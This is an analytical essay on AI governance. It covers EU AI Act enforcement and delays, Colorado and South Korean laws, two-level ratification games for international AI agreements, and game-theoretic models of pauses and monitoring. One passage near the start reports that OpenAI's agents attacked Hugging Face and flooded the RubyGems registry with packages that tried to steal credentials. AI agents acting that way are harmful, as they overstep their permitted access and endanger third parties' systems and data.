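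By early December, the office had asked questions but had not fined either company or restricted a model. It is too soon to call the rules unenforced, because under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years from opening its case against the social network X in December 2023 to imposing a first fine. Bloomberg adds that proceedings could worsen relations with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. That risk lowers the Commission's payoff from enforcing in the enforce-or-waive game. Regnier's public threat lowers its payoff from waiving, because doing nothing would now embarrass the Commission.

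Unclear law may protect developers as well. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still being tested, and a court may have to decide. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does cover such a model if it gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and later applied it to models. The definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so an AI agent breaking into a company's servers might not count. The Commission's guidelines do include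 serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Colorado's replacement and South Korea's grace period

Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems shows how a postponement can lead to a weaker rule. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to apply in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, weeks before that date, Polis signed a weaker replacement. The original duties never applied to anyone, so a company that had not prepared to comply with them saved money. By mid-2025, as Kraus notes,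 Polis himself supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which gave companies another reason to wait.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That grace period was still running in early December 2026. The act requires companies, among other things, to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Even without the grace period, the maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, would do little to deter a large developer.

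A grace period has an advantage over a postponement because companies still have to work out what the law requires and officials learn which parts cause trouble, while nobody is fined for an honest mistake. In the formula, losing the first year's penalty reduces the value of compliance only from 100 to 90, provided that companies expect the fines to start on time. The EU did much the same with general-purpose models, applying the duties a year before the fines. South Korea's promise of "at least" a year is less definite, and the government could extend it without changing the law.

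### Lost credibility or repair

One reading of the European postponement is that the EU gave in to pressure and taught companies that its deadlines are negotiable. The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 and proposed one in November. Companies that had waited turned out to be right, because those that had hired staff and consultants for the August 2026 deadline had spent the money too early. The Omnibus also softened some rules. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support this.

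On the other reading, the EU repaired a law that nobody could yet have applied properly. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the Commission had recognised only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. If the original date had stood, companies would have faced heavy duties with no standard to follow and, in several countries, no authority to ask. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began on schedule on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

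The second reading explains more of the evidence, especially why the EU postponed only the rules that were not ready. But a sensible repair can still damage credibility, because even a company that doesn't think the Commission is weak may expect another delay if it thinks the Commission will be late with its standards again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, which suggests that some might.

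Share prices could in principle distinguish the two readings. Suppose a rule would cost a company 10 a year for ever, for a total cost of 100 with d = 0.9. If investors see the delay as a repair, a 16-month postponement cuts the total to about 87. If they also conclude that the rule now has a 25% chance of repeal each year, the total falls to about 27, and the share price should rise far more. In practice, compliance costs are too small to show up in the share price of a company like Airbus. Firms that sell testing and certification would be better subjects, since their shares should fall. Researchers could instead ask the same companies before and after the Omnibus how much they had budgeted for compliance. Nobody appears to have published either test for this postponement.

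For now, the best check is whether the standards are ready by mid-2027. If most of them are still missing then, another postponement would again look like a repair, though of a failure that the first delay was meant to give the Commission time to prevent. If they are ready and the Commission still proposes a delay, companies will have good reason to treat the next European deadline as negotiable.

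## Ratification and the bargaining range for international AI agreements

Governments often hesitate to restrict their own developers because foreign competitors may not face the same limits. An international agreement could put similar limits on developers in several countries. But each government would need domestic approval (ratification), and the people who resist a national rule could also resist ratifying the agreement.

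In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiations as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. A government's win-set is the set of international agreements that could win ratification at home. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Legislators can only accept or reject the deal, because changing it would reopen the talks abroad.

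Putnam had trade, arms control and economic summits in mind, so applying his theory to AI is an analogy. He also used "ratification" broadly. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. An army that refused to open its data centres to foreign inspectors could defeat an AI agreement in the same way.

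Domestic politics can also make a deal possible. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that each government contained a minority that wanted the promised policy but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators invited foreigners to press them harder on oil imports. An American official who wants audits of AI developers might welcome a foreign demand for them.

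### A bargain with one reluctant legislator

Suppose AI agreements run from 0 (no agreement) to 10 (the strictest), and each party accepts any agreement that is closer to its ideal than 0 is. The numbers here and in the later examples are invented. Two governments have ideals of 6 and 7, so if no one else had to approve the agreement, they would settle between 6 and 7.

Now suppose one government needs the vote of a legislator whose ideal is 2. She accepts at most 4, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. Both governments would like something stricter, but they prefer 4 to anything weaker, so the deal falls to 4. If her ideal is 0, she rejects every agreement and there is no deal.

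The legislator's constraint hurts both governments here because both want more than she will accept. It can help her own government if the two governments want different things. Suppose the home government's ideal is 4, the foreign government's is 8, and without a legislator they would meet halfway, at 6.

| Home legislator's ideal | Deal | Home government's distance from its ideal | Foreign government's distance from its ideal |
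|---|---|---|---|
| No legislator needed | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | None | 4 | 8 |

If the legislator who must ratify an agreement is moderately reluctant, the home government gets exactly what it wants. As the legislator becomes more reluctant, the government does no better than it would have without the legislator, and eventually does worse.

### Does a constrained negotiator gain?

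During the Panama Canal talks, American diplomats warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. They were trying to turn a constraint at home into a bargaining advantage, a tactic Schelling had described. In later models, such constraints help only under certain conditions.

*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) found that pointing to a hawkish legislature wins concessions only if the legislature is not too hawkish, as in the table. It also found that if an election leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will accept, a wider gap between what the two want makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign government. *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* (Butler, 2004) objected that this method of solving the bargain leaves out compromises that negotiators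 should be expected to make, so the exact predictions depend on how one models the bargaining.

Governments sometimes sign agreements that their legislatures reject because they are uncertain what the legislatures will accept. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) showed that a domestic constraint does not endanger ratification if negotiators know what their own side will accept. If they don't know, ratification may fail, although a constrained negotiator can still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

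In the first example, the governments might not know whether the legislator will accept 4 or only 3. Each unit of strictness up to 6 is worth 1 to them, so a deal at 3 is worth 3 for certain. A deal at 4 is worth more on average if its chance of approval is above 75%. At 80%, it is worth 3.2, so they choose it despite a 20% chance of getting nothing. Putnam calls this kind of failed ratification involuntary defection, because the leader meant to keep the promise but could not get it approved. A foreign government that sees this risk may demand extra concessions for taking it.

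Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a negotiator under a high domestic constraint gets a better deal against one under a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained. But if the two sides are unsure about each other's constraints, the opposite can happen, or they can delay so long that both lose.

For AI, these results suggest that an American president can use the Senate to refuse a particular demand, such as access for Chinese inspectors to a military site. They give less support to the idea that a hostile Congress would produce a better agreement overall. A president who wants real limits on Chinese developers has little to offer in return if the Senate rejects all limits on American ones.

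### Elections before and after a deal

Leaders have to consider voters even when no legislature will vote on the deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that formal ratification is rare and that voters are the more common constraint, because opponents can make an agreement an issue at the next election.

The Bonn summit shows how an election can delay a promised policy. Carter's domestic advisers disliked freeing oil prices, which would lose him votes, and they persuaded him to postpone the full effect until after the 1980 election. The United States still kept its promise, but other governments had to wait about three years, and by then Carter had lost the election.

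In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020), Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad model governments that negotiate environmental treaties while seeking re-election. In the model, the prospect of an election tends to lead governments to sign treaties with bigger promises but weak enforcement, because a treaty that only the incumbent's party would honour gives voters who care about the environment a reason to keep that party in office. An AI agreement with ambitious aims and no inspectors could help an incumbent in the same way, especially if polls show that voters want action.

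### Three American routes

A U.S. president can make a binding international agreement in three ways, which differ in how much support they need from Congress and in what they let the president require of AI developers.

| Route | Approval | Duties on developers without a further law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Only those that courts can apply directly from the text |
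| Congressional-executive agreement | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Whatever the approving statute contains |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Only what existing law already lets the president demand |

A treaty can bind the United States abroad without changing what American companies must do. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if the treaty was meant to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. Treaties also cannot create crimes or spend public money by themselves. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors. A treaty on AI training would probably need a similar law, which the House would also have to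 approve.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids this second step, because the law that approves the agreement can also impose the duties. Congress has used this route mainly for trade, but it also approved a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles. In trade, it has sometimes promised to vote on an agreement without amending it. Putnam traces this practice to Congress's earlier refusal to abolish a method of valuing imports that American negotiators had already agreed to give up. To reassure foreign governments, a 1974 act then guaranteed a vote without amendments on later trade deals.

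Under a sole executive agreement, the president could promise to share government test results or to warn another country about a dangerous model. He could also tighten controls on chip exports or use existing powers over industry, as Biden did when he required reports on large training runs. He probably could not require a licence for training or ban a model, because no statute clearly gives him that power.

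The way a government plans to approve an agreement can affect its wording. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on rich countries' emission targets. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. An AI agreement written to avoid needing Congress's approval might similarly say that developers "should" test their models.

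The size of the required majority also affects whether disagreement at home helps or hurts. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of the people who must ratify would accept agreement A but not B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Both agreements then have 55% support, so under simple majority rule the negotiator has two possible deals. If 90% were in the first group, only A could pass.

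But a divided country has this advantage only if a simple majority is enough to approve an agreement. With 55% support, neither agreement could pass as a treaty or overcome a filibuster. American legislators who disagree about whether an AI deal should focus on audits or on chips could defeat both versions. A special procedure like the one for trade would let either version pass, but Congress would first have to agree to it.

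If every Democrat in the new Senate voted in favor, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes and a congressional-executive agreement would need four. Trump might win those votes more easily for an agreement he had negotiated than Democrats could for a bill he opposed. But some Democrats might refuse to support a deal he made with China, and he would then need more Republicans.

### The US-China dialogue

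After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

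Talks and a channel for messages need no vote in Congress and impose no duties on developers. They are barely above 0 on the earlier scale, which is why both governments could accept them easily. Even opponents of binding limits may accept talks. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call dialogue on AI safety wise but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept formal constraints. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat, and they doubt that any country would give inspectors the access to models and code needed to detect cheating.

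The incident channel could still show developers how serious the two governments are. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and so far only state laws in the United States require developers to report them. If the administration asked Congress for a national reporting requirement to supply the channel with information, developers would have reason to expect more than talks.

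A larger bargain would probably have to include something besides AI. Putnam noted that a negotiator can sometimes win over a domestic opponent with a foreign concession that no domestic law could provide. A farm-state senator with little interest in AI might vote for an agreement that also committed China to buying American crops. Such a concession helps ratification only if it wins the missing votes, however much it is worth to the country.

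Chips are the more obvious thing to trade, because China wants them and they bear directly on AI. In Schelling's terms, the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, proposed for the annual defence bill, would make an American refusal to sell them more credible. But it would also remove one of the few things the president could offer in return for limits on Chinese developers, unless Congress let him lift the ban as part of a deal.

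### Constraints on China's leadership

China has no competitive national elections, and its legislature is unlikely to reject a treaty that the Communist Party leadership supports. Its negotiators therefore have more freedom to agree, but by Putnam's reasoning they also have a harder time claiming that domestic opposition prevents a concession.

Xi may still be limited in what he can agree to. Putnam points out that ratification need not be democratic, and gives the example of the Japanese military's special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff likewise assume that leaders in any political system have to satisfy special interests as well as protect their hold on office. A Chinese AI agreement would need the cooperation of groups including the armed forces, the ministries responsible for technology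 and security, and the local governments and companies that have invested in data centres.

These groups do not all want the same things. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that some of them had planned to order in large numbers. The companies wanted computing power, but officials wanted them to use Chinese chips. An agreement that gave China access to American chips in exchange for limits on training might therefore please companies such as Alibaba and disappoint officials who want China to be self-sufficient.

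Public opinion can matter too. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests to show foreign governments that backing down would damage them politically at home, and suppress protests when they want room to compromise. Because the leadership can partly choose how constrained it appears, its claims about domestic pressure are hard to judge.

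The treaty banning all nuclear tests is a useful comparison. China and the United States both signed it in 1996, and neither has ratified it. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against it in 1999. China never held a comparable public vote, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its military objected or its leaders were waiting for the Americans. Tarar's warning about uncertainty therefore seems more relevant to AI than his finding that the more constrained side gains. American negotiators may push too hard because they assume Xi has no constraints, or concede too much because he has exaggerated his constraints and they believe him.

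### The Council of Europe convention

The most formal agreement so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its conventions. This one requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's members.

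The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but a year later no signatory had ratified it. The Biden administration left office without sending it to the Senate. Governments could announce their support immediately by signing the convention, without first settling how to carry it out, as they would have had to do to ratify it.

Developers would probably notice little change even after ratification. Governments must apply the convention's rules to public bodies but can address the risks from private companies in other ways. The convention also excludes national security and most research on systems not yet in use, which would include much of the training of new models. In early 2024 Euractiv reported that the United States had pushed to limit the duties on private companies. If so, American negotiators obtained a weaker text that their government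 then did not ratify. They gained in Schelling's sense, but other countries made the concession without getting American participation in return.

Defenders of such conventions see a broad text as a start. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that a framework convention sets general obligations that governments can later make specific in additional agreements called protocols. This makes the first ratification easier but leaves the more burdensome obligations for a later one. The US Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992. Five years later it voted 95 to 0 against joining any protocol that bound rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

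### Treaties that would limit training

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, all below the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development. Other researchers in their review think countries could not ratify any such treaty in the short to medium term, and prefer voluntary standards and codes of conduct.

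The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with at least ten times that many. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth roughly $500,000) into monitored facilities. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The agreement would also restrict research that could make AI much more capable or cheaper to train.

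This draft belongs near 10 on the earlier scale. No president could carry it out alone, because it requires a national agency with powers over private chips, laboratories and research. Even if 67 senators approved the treaty, Congress would still have to pass laws to create those powers. Companies could challenge those laws in court as an unconstitutional taking of property or restriction on speech, and the treaty would not prevent this because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

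MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft at once. It suggests that they begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training. The September channel resembles the second step. A president can take the early steps with little help from Congress, so success there is little evidence that the later ones could win approval. Meanwhile, an accident could enlarge the win-set, or, as Callander expects, the industry could become strong enough to shrink it.

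### When a model treats each country as one person

Much of the game theory about AI races leaves ratification out. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats two countries as single decision-makers that either race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races is more likely to beat a pausing rival, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. If that happens, both countries lose C, where winning safely is worth 1.

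If the rival pauses, a country does better to pause as well when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) · (1 − P) − 1,

where W is the winner's advantage, s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and P is the country's chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (P = 0.5, W = 1, σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races. Between these values, it should pause only if it trusts the rival to pause too.

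Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve each country's own interests. They acknowledge that countries are not single actors and that the American election cycle may favour short-term decisions over the national interest. But leaving domestic politics out of the model also affects the trust on which the model depends. With the same payoffs, a country that puts C at 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival has at least a 79% chance of pausing. If it puts C at 3, about 48% is enough. Suppose an American president sincerely offers to pause, but the necessary law has a 60% chance of passing. China should then pause if it puts C at 3 and race if it puts C at 2. If the American pause were certain, China would pause in both cases.

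The model also gives each country one estimate of C, although American parties and presidents may differ sharply about it. Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's 2023 executive order as evidence that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but Trump had revoked it more than a year before they published. Researchers and voters may have come to see the danger as greater over that period, but the government's policy changed with the presidency.

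Domestic politics could also make a moratorium easier than the model suggests. A president might agree to a pause because voters fear AI, even if his advisers think the country would gain by racing. But he might also reject a pause that would benefit the country because his opponents would call it surrender to China.

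## Whether an agreement outlasts the government that signed it

A government that ratifies an AI agreement may leave office long before the agreement ends. Any five-year limit on training would span at least one American presidential election, so other countries would have to judge whether the next president would keep the agreement, as well as the current one. Most of the theory on this problem comes from research on military crises and environmental treaties and applies to AI by analogy, but four recent papers deal with AI directly.

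### What voters do to a leader who breaks a promise

A leader who breaks a public commitment may suffer politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each of two governments can attack, back down or let the dispute continue. The audience cost of backing down grows as the crisis continues, until both sides would rather fight than back down. A government whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to back down, so its opponent takes it more seriously. Fearon expected this to help democracies, where voters can remove a leader.

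In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared two ways a leader can make a threat believable. He can tie his hands, like Schelling's house buyer, by arranging a penalty that he will suffer only if he fails to follow through. Or he can sink costs by spending something he cannot recover whatever he does later. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

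A president who told voters that the United States would stop large training runs for as long as China did would be tying his hands. If he paid for inspection centres before the agreement began, he would be sinking costs. The spending might show that he was serious, but it would give his successor no reason to keep the limit, because the money would be gone either way.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish leaders who back down from a threat. He gave 1,127 American adults a story about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president stays out, and in another he threatens to use force and then does nothing. Of those who read the first version, 33% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 49% of those who read the second. Disapproval was higher still when the president went further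 before backing down.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected that leaders rarely make threats as clear as the one in Tomz's story. They found that presidents in real crises preferred vague statements that left room for retreat, and that the public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the president's earlier words. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September fits this account, because it contains no promise specific enough for voters to notice a breach.

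In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. In their basic model, a promise reassures a rival only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking it. They doubt that audience costs are that large, since American voters may forgive a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefits. Sinking costs up front works even less well, because an aggressive government would do the same to avoid an attack while it built up its lead.

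In Tomz's story, the same president makes the threat and abandons it. An election, however, can bring in a new president who campaigned against the agreement and would lose votes by keeping it. Patell and Guest call this a type shift, meaning that a country's aims can change when its leaders do, so evidence about the current leaders may be little help in predicting what the next ones will do.

### Why an incumbent might want a treaty that its opponents would break

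Incumbents can also gain from an agreement that may not survive, as in Battaglini and Harstad's model of weak treaties. In the working-paper version (2016), which deals with environmental treaties, the incumbent and a foreign government first negotiate a treaty, including a penalty for not complying. After an election, the winner decides whether to comply or accept the penalty.

Suppose a country with two political parties, a safety party and a growth party, has signed an AI treaty that limits training. In this example, with invented numbers, the safety party thinks the limit costs the country 2, the median voter thinks 5, and the growth party thinks 8. Whichever party is in office complies if the penalty for breaking the treaty is larger than its own estimate of the cost.

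| Penalty | Safety party in office | Growth party in office | Better for the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | No difference |
| 3 | Complies | Refuses | Growth party, by 2 |
| 7 | Complies | Refuses | Safety party, by 2 |
| 9 | Complies | Complies | No difference |

With a penalty of 1 or 9, the parties would act alike, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. With a penalty between 2 and 8, compliance depends on who wins, and Battaglini and Harstad call such a treaty weak. An incumbent from the safety party wants a penalty just below 8, because the median voter would then rather comply, and only the safety party would do so. An incumbent from the growth party wants a penalty of about 2, because the voter would rather pay it than accept the limit, and only the growth party would refuse to comply. If holding office is valuable enough, either incumbent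 signs a weak treaty, even when the two countries would be better off with a treaty that both parties would honour, or with no treaty.

Weak treaties also promise more. Suppose each unit of restraint costs the home country 4, and the value of a further unit to the foreign country is 10 − x once the treaty requires x units. If both parties would comply, the governments agree on 6 units, where another unit is worth exactly what it costs. Now suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and the growth party would deliver 4 units less than the treaty requires. The governments then choose x so that

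0.5(10 − x) + 0.5(10 − (x − 4)) = 4,

which gives x = 8. The treaty promises 8 units instead of 6, and the foreign country receives either 8 or 4, depending on the election.

Battaglini and Harstad cite the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 as evidence. American negotiators expected resistance in the Senate and aimed only to hold emissions at their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore then took charge and pushed them to accept a 7% cut. Gore lost the presidential election of 2000, and George W. Bush rejected the protocol the next year. Canada ratified it under a Liberal government and withdrew under a Conservative one.

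The model can explain this sequence, but Gore may simply have wanted to rescue the talks. The Senate's 95–0 vote also suggests that the treaty would have been hard to ratify even if he had won. Battaglini and Harstad also tested the theory on forty years of environmental treaties across a large group of countries. Their results were consistent with it, but they call this evidence preliminary.

For the model to apply to AI, the parties would need to disagree clearly about the cost of limits, and enough voters would need to care about the difference. Neither condition was evident in the United States in December 2026. Republicans and Democrats were both divided internally over AI rules, and the exit polls did not show how many people had changed their vote because of AI. Trump also cannot run again in 2028, so any electoral benefit from a treaty he signed would go to his party's next candidate.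 A strict limit on training with a mild penalty, signed shortly before an election, would be the clearest sign that the model applied.

The model also predicts that governments may hold back technology that makes compliance cheaper, because if compliance became cheap enough, both political parties would comply and the incumbent would lose the electoral advantage. The AI equivalent might be a government that neglected research on cheap ways to verify a training limit, though nobody appears to have documented such a case.

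### Whether a legislature's approval helps

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues that legislatures make international promises more credible. Their involvement shows foreign governments how much support an agreement has at home, and legislators who have approved it are more likely to pass the laws and budgets it needs. She found that EU countries whose parliaments had a regular role in European policy, such as Denmark, were better at putting European rules into national law.

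Two American withdrawals seem to support her. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the United States out, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was a political commitment and was not legally binding on the United States. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 required. Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018.

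But presidents tend to avoid a vote when they expect to lose it. The Paris and Iran agreements may have been short-lived because so many legislators opposed them, in which case holding a vote would have ended them sooner.

A Senate vote doesn't stop a later president from leaving a treaty either, as the Open Skies Treaty showed. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, by 88 votes to 2, and Bush withdrew from it in 2002. But the treaty still lasted thirty years, through six changes of president, which gives Martin's view some support.

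Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has ruled on it. For an AI agreement, the law that imposed the limits on American developers may matter more, because Congress could write it to stay in force even if the agreement ended.

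### A partner that expects to be stronger later

Agreements can also fail without a change of government. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon described a country that is growing stronger and wants to promise its rival not to demand more later. Nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when a large, rapid shift in power outweighs what the two sides save by not fighting.

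A race to build advanced AI could have the same structure. Suppose two countries can share benefits worth 100 in each of two periods if they do not race. If they race now, the leader expects 70 in each period and its rival 30, but each loses a total of 10 by racing, so racing is worth 130 to the leader.

By the second period, the rival will be ahead. The former leader could then expect only 30 from a race, minus its cost of 10, so it would have to accept an offer of 20. The most the rival can credibly offer is therefore 100 now and 20 later. This total of 120 is less than the 130 the leader expects from racing now, so the leader races. Both would do better if the rival could bind itself to give the leader 70 in each period, because the leader would receive 140 instead of 130 and the rival 60 instead of 50. If the shift were smaller and the leader could expect 50 from a later race, before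 costs, the rival could offer 100 now and 40 later, and the leader would accept.

It is unclear whether the United States or China will gain bargaining power over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. American officials may expect automated research to widen that lead, while Chinese officials may expect their own chips to close it. If so, each government would sign an agreement expecting to be able to demand better terms later.

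### How time runs out during a pause

During a pause, countries can become more able to break the agreement even while both comply with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI systems when one is six months ahead. They continue safety research, and their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the leader's lead, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would have more computing power and need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7. The leader would have only that long to discover the cheating and respond, so its time to respond would shrink as the pause went on, even though the visible gap stayed the same.

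In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m findings a month and lowers each country's payoff by 27m. If a finding comes in time, the paused country resumes development, and both get 1.0.

With w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

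m ≥ (1/w) · ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/w.

Each country will pay for monitoring only if it costs no more than the 1.5 that the country gains from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is shorter than that, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

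In the example, the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating catches it only about 32% of the time. That is enough because a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
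| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the most advanced level first. Even when a pause can hold, the countries may end up racing if each expects the other to cheat.

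The model also leaves out elections. Gan states that it does not solve renegotiation, repeated renewals or the interaction between governments and their own laboratories. *In the Shadow of Elections* models how governments renegotiate agreements before and after an election, but it deals with international agreements in general, not AI specifically.

A rough extension of Gan's example suggests how much elections could matter. Suppose the next government has a 20% chance of openly abandoning the pause, after which both countries would race. The expected gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the countries will pay for less monitoring and need at least 8.6 months to respond instead of 6.9. The pause can then hold only until about month 12. If the chance of abandonment is above 43%, the pause cannot start.

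Domestic politics could also slow the response to cheating. If a president needed a vote in Congress before American developers could resume training, or if a new administration took two months to appoint the responsible officials, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Requiring a vote in Congress, which protects an agreement from an impulsive president, could therefore make cheating more attractive to the other side.

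A short pause could begin and end under one president. If it began at the inauguration in January 2029, month 18.9 would fall in August 2030. But a plan by the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

### Deciding in advance how an agreement ends

Negotiators cannot bind every future government, but they can agree on what happens when one wants to leave. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap the computing power used to train a model. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he surveys includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

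He recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

If the cap had a fixed term, a new government that disliked it could wait for it to end instead of breaking it. But Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to lapse can spend the time preparing to expand. A government that wanted the cap to end could also reject any conditions for relaxing it, and then refuse to extend it.

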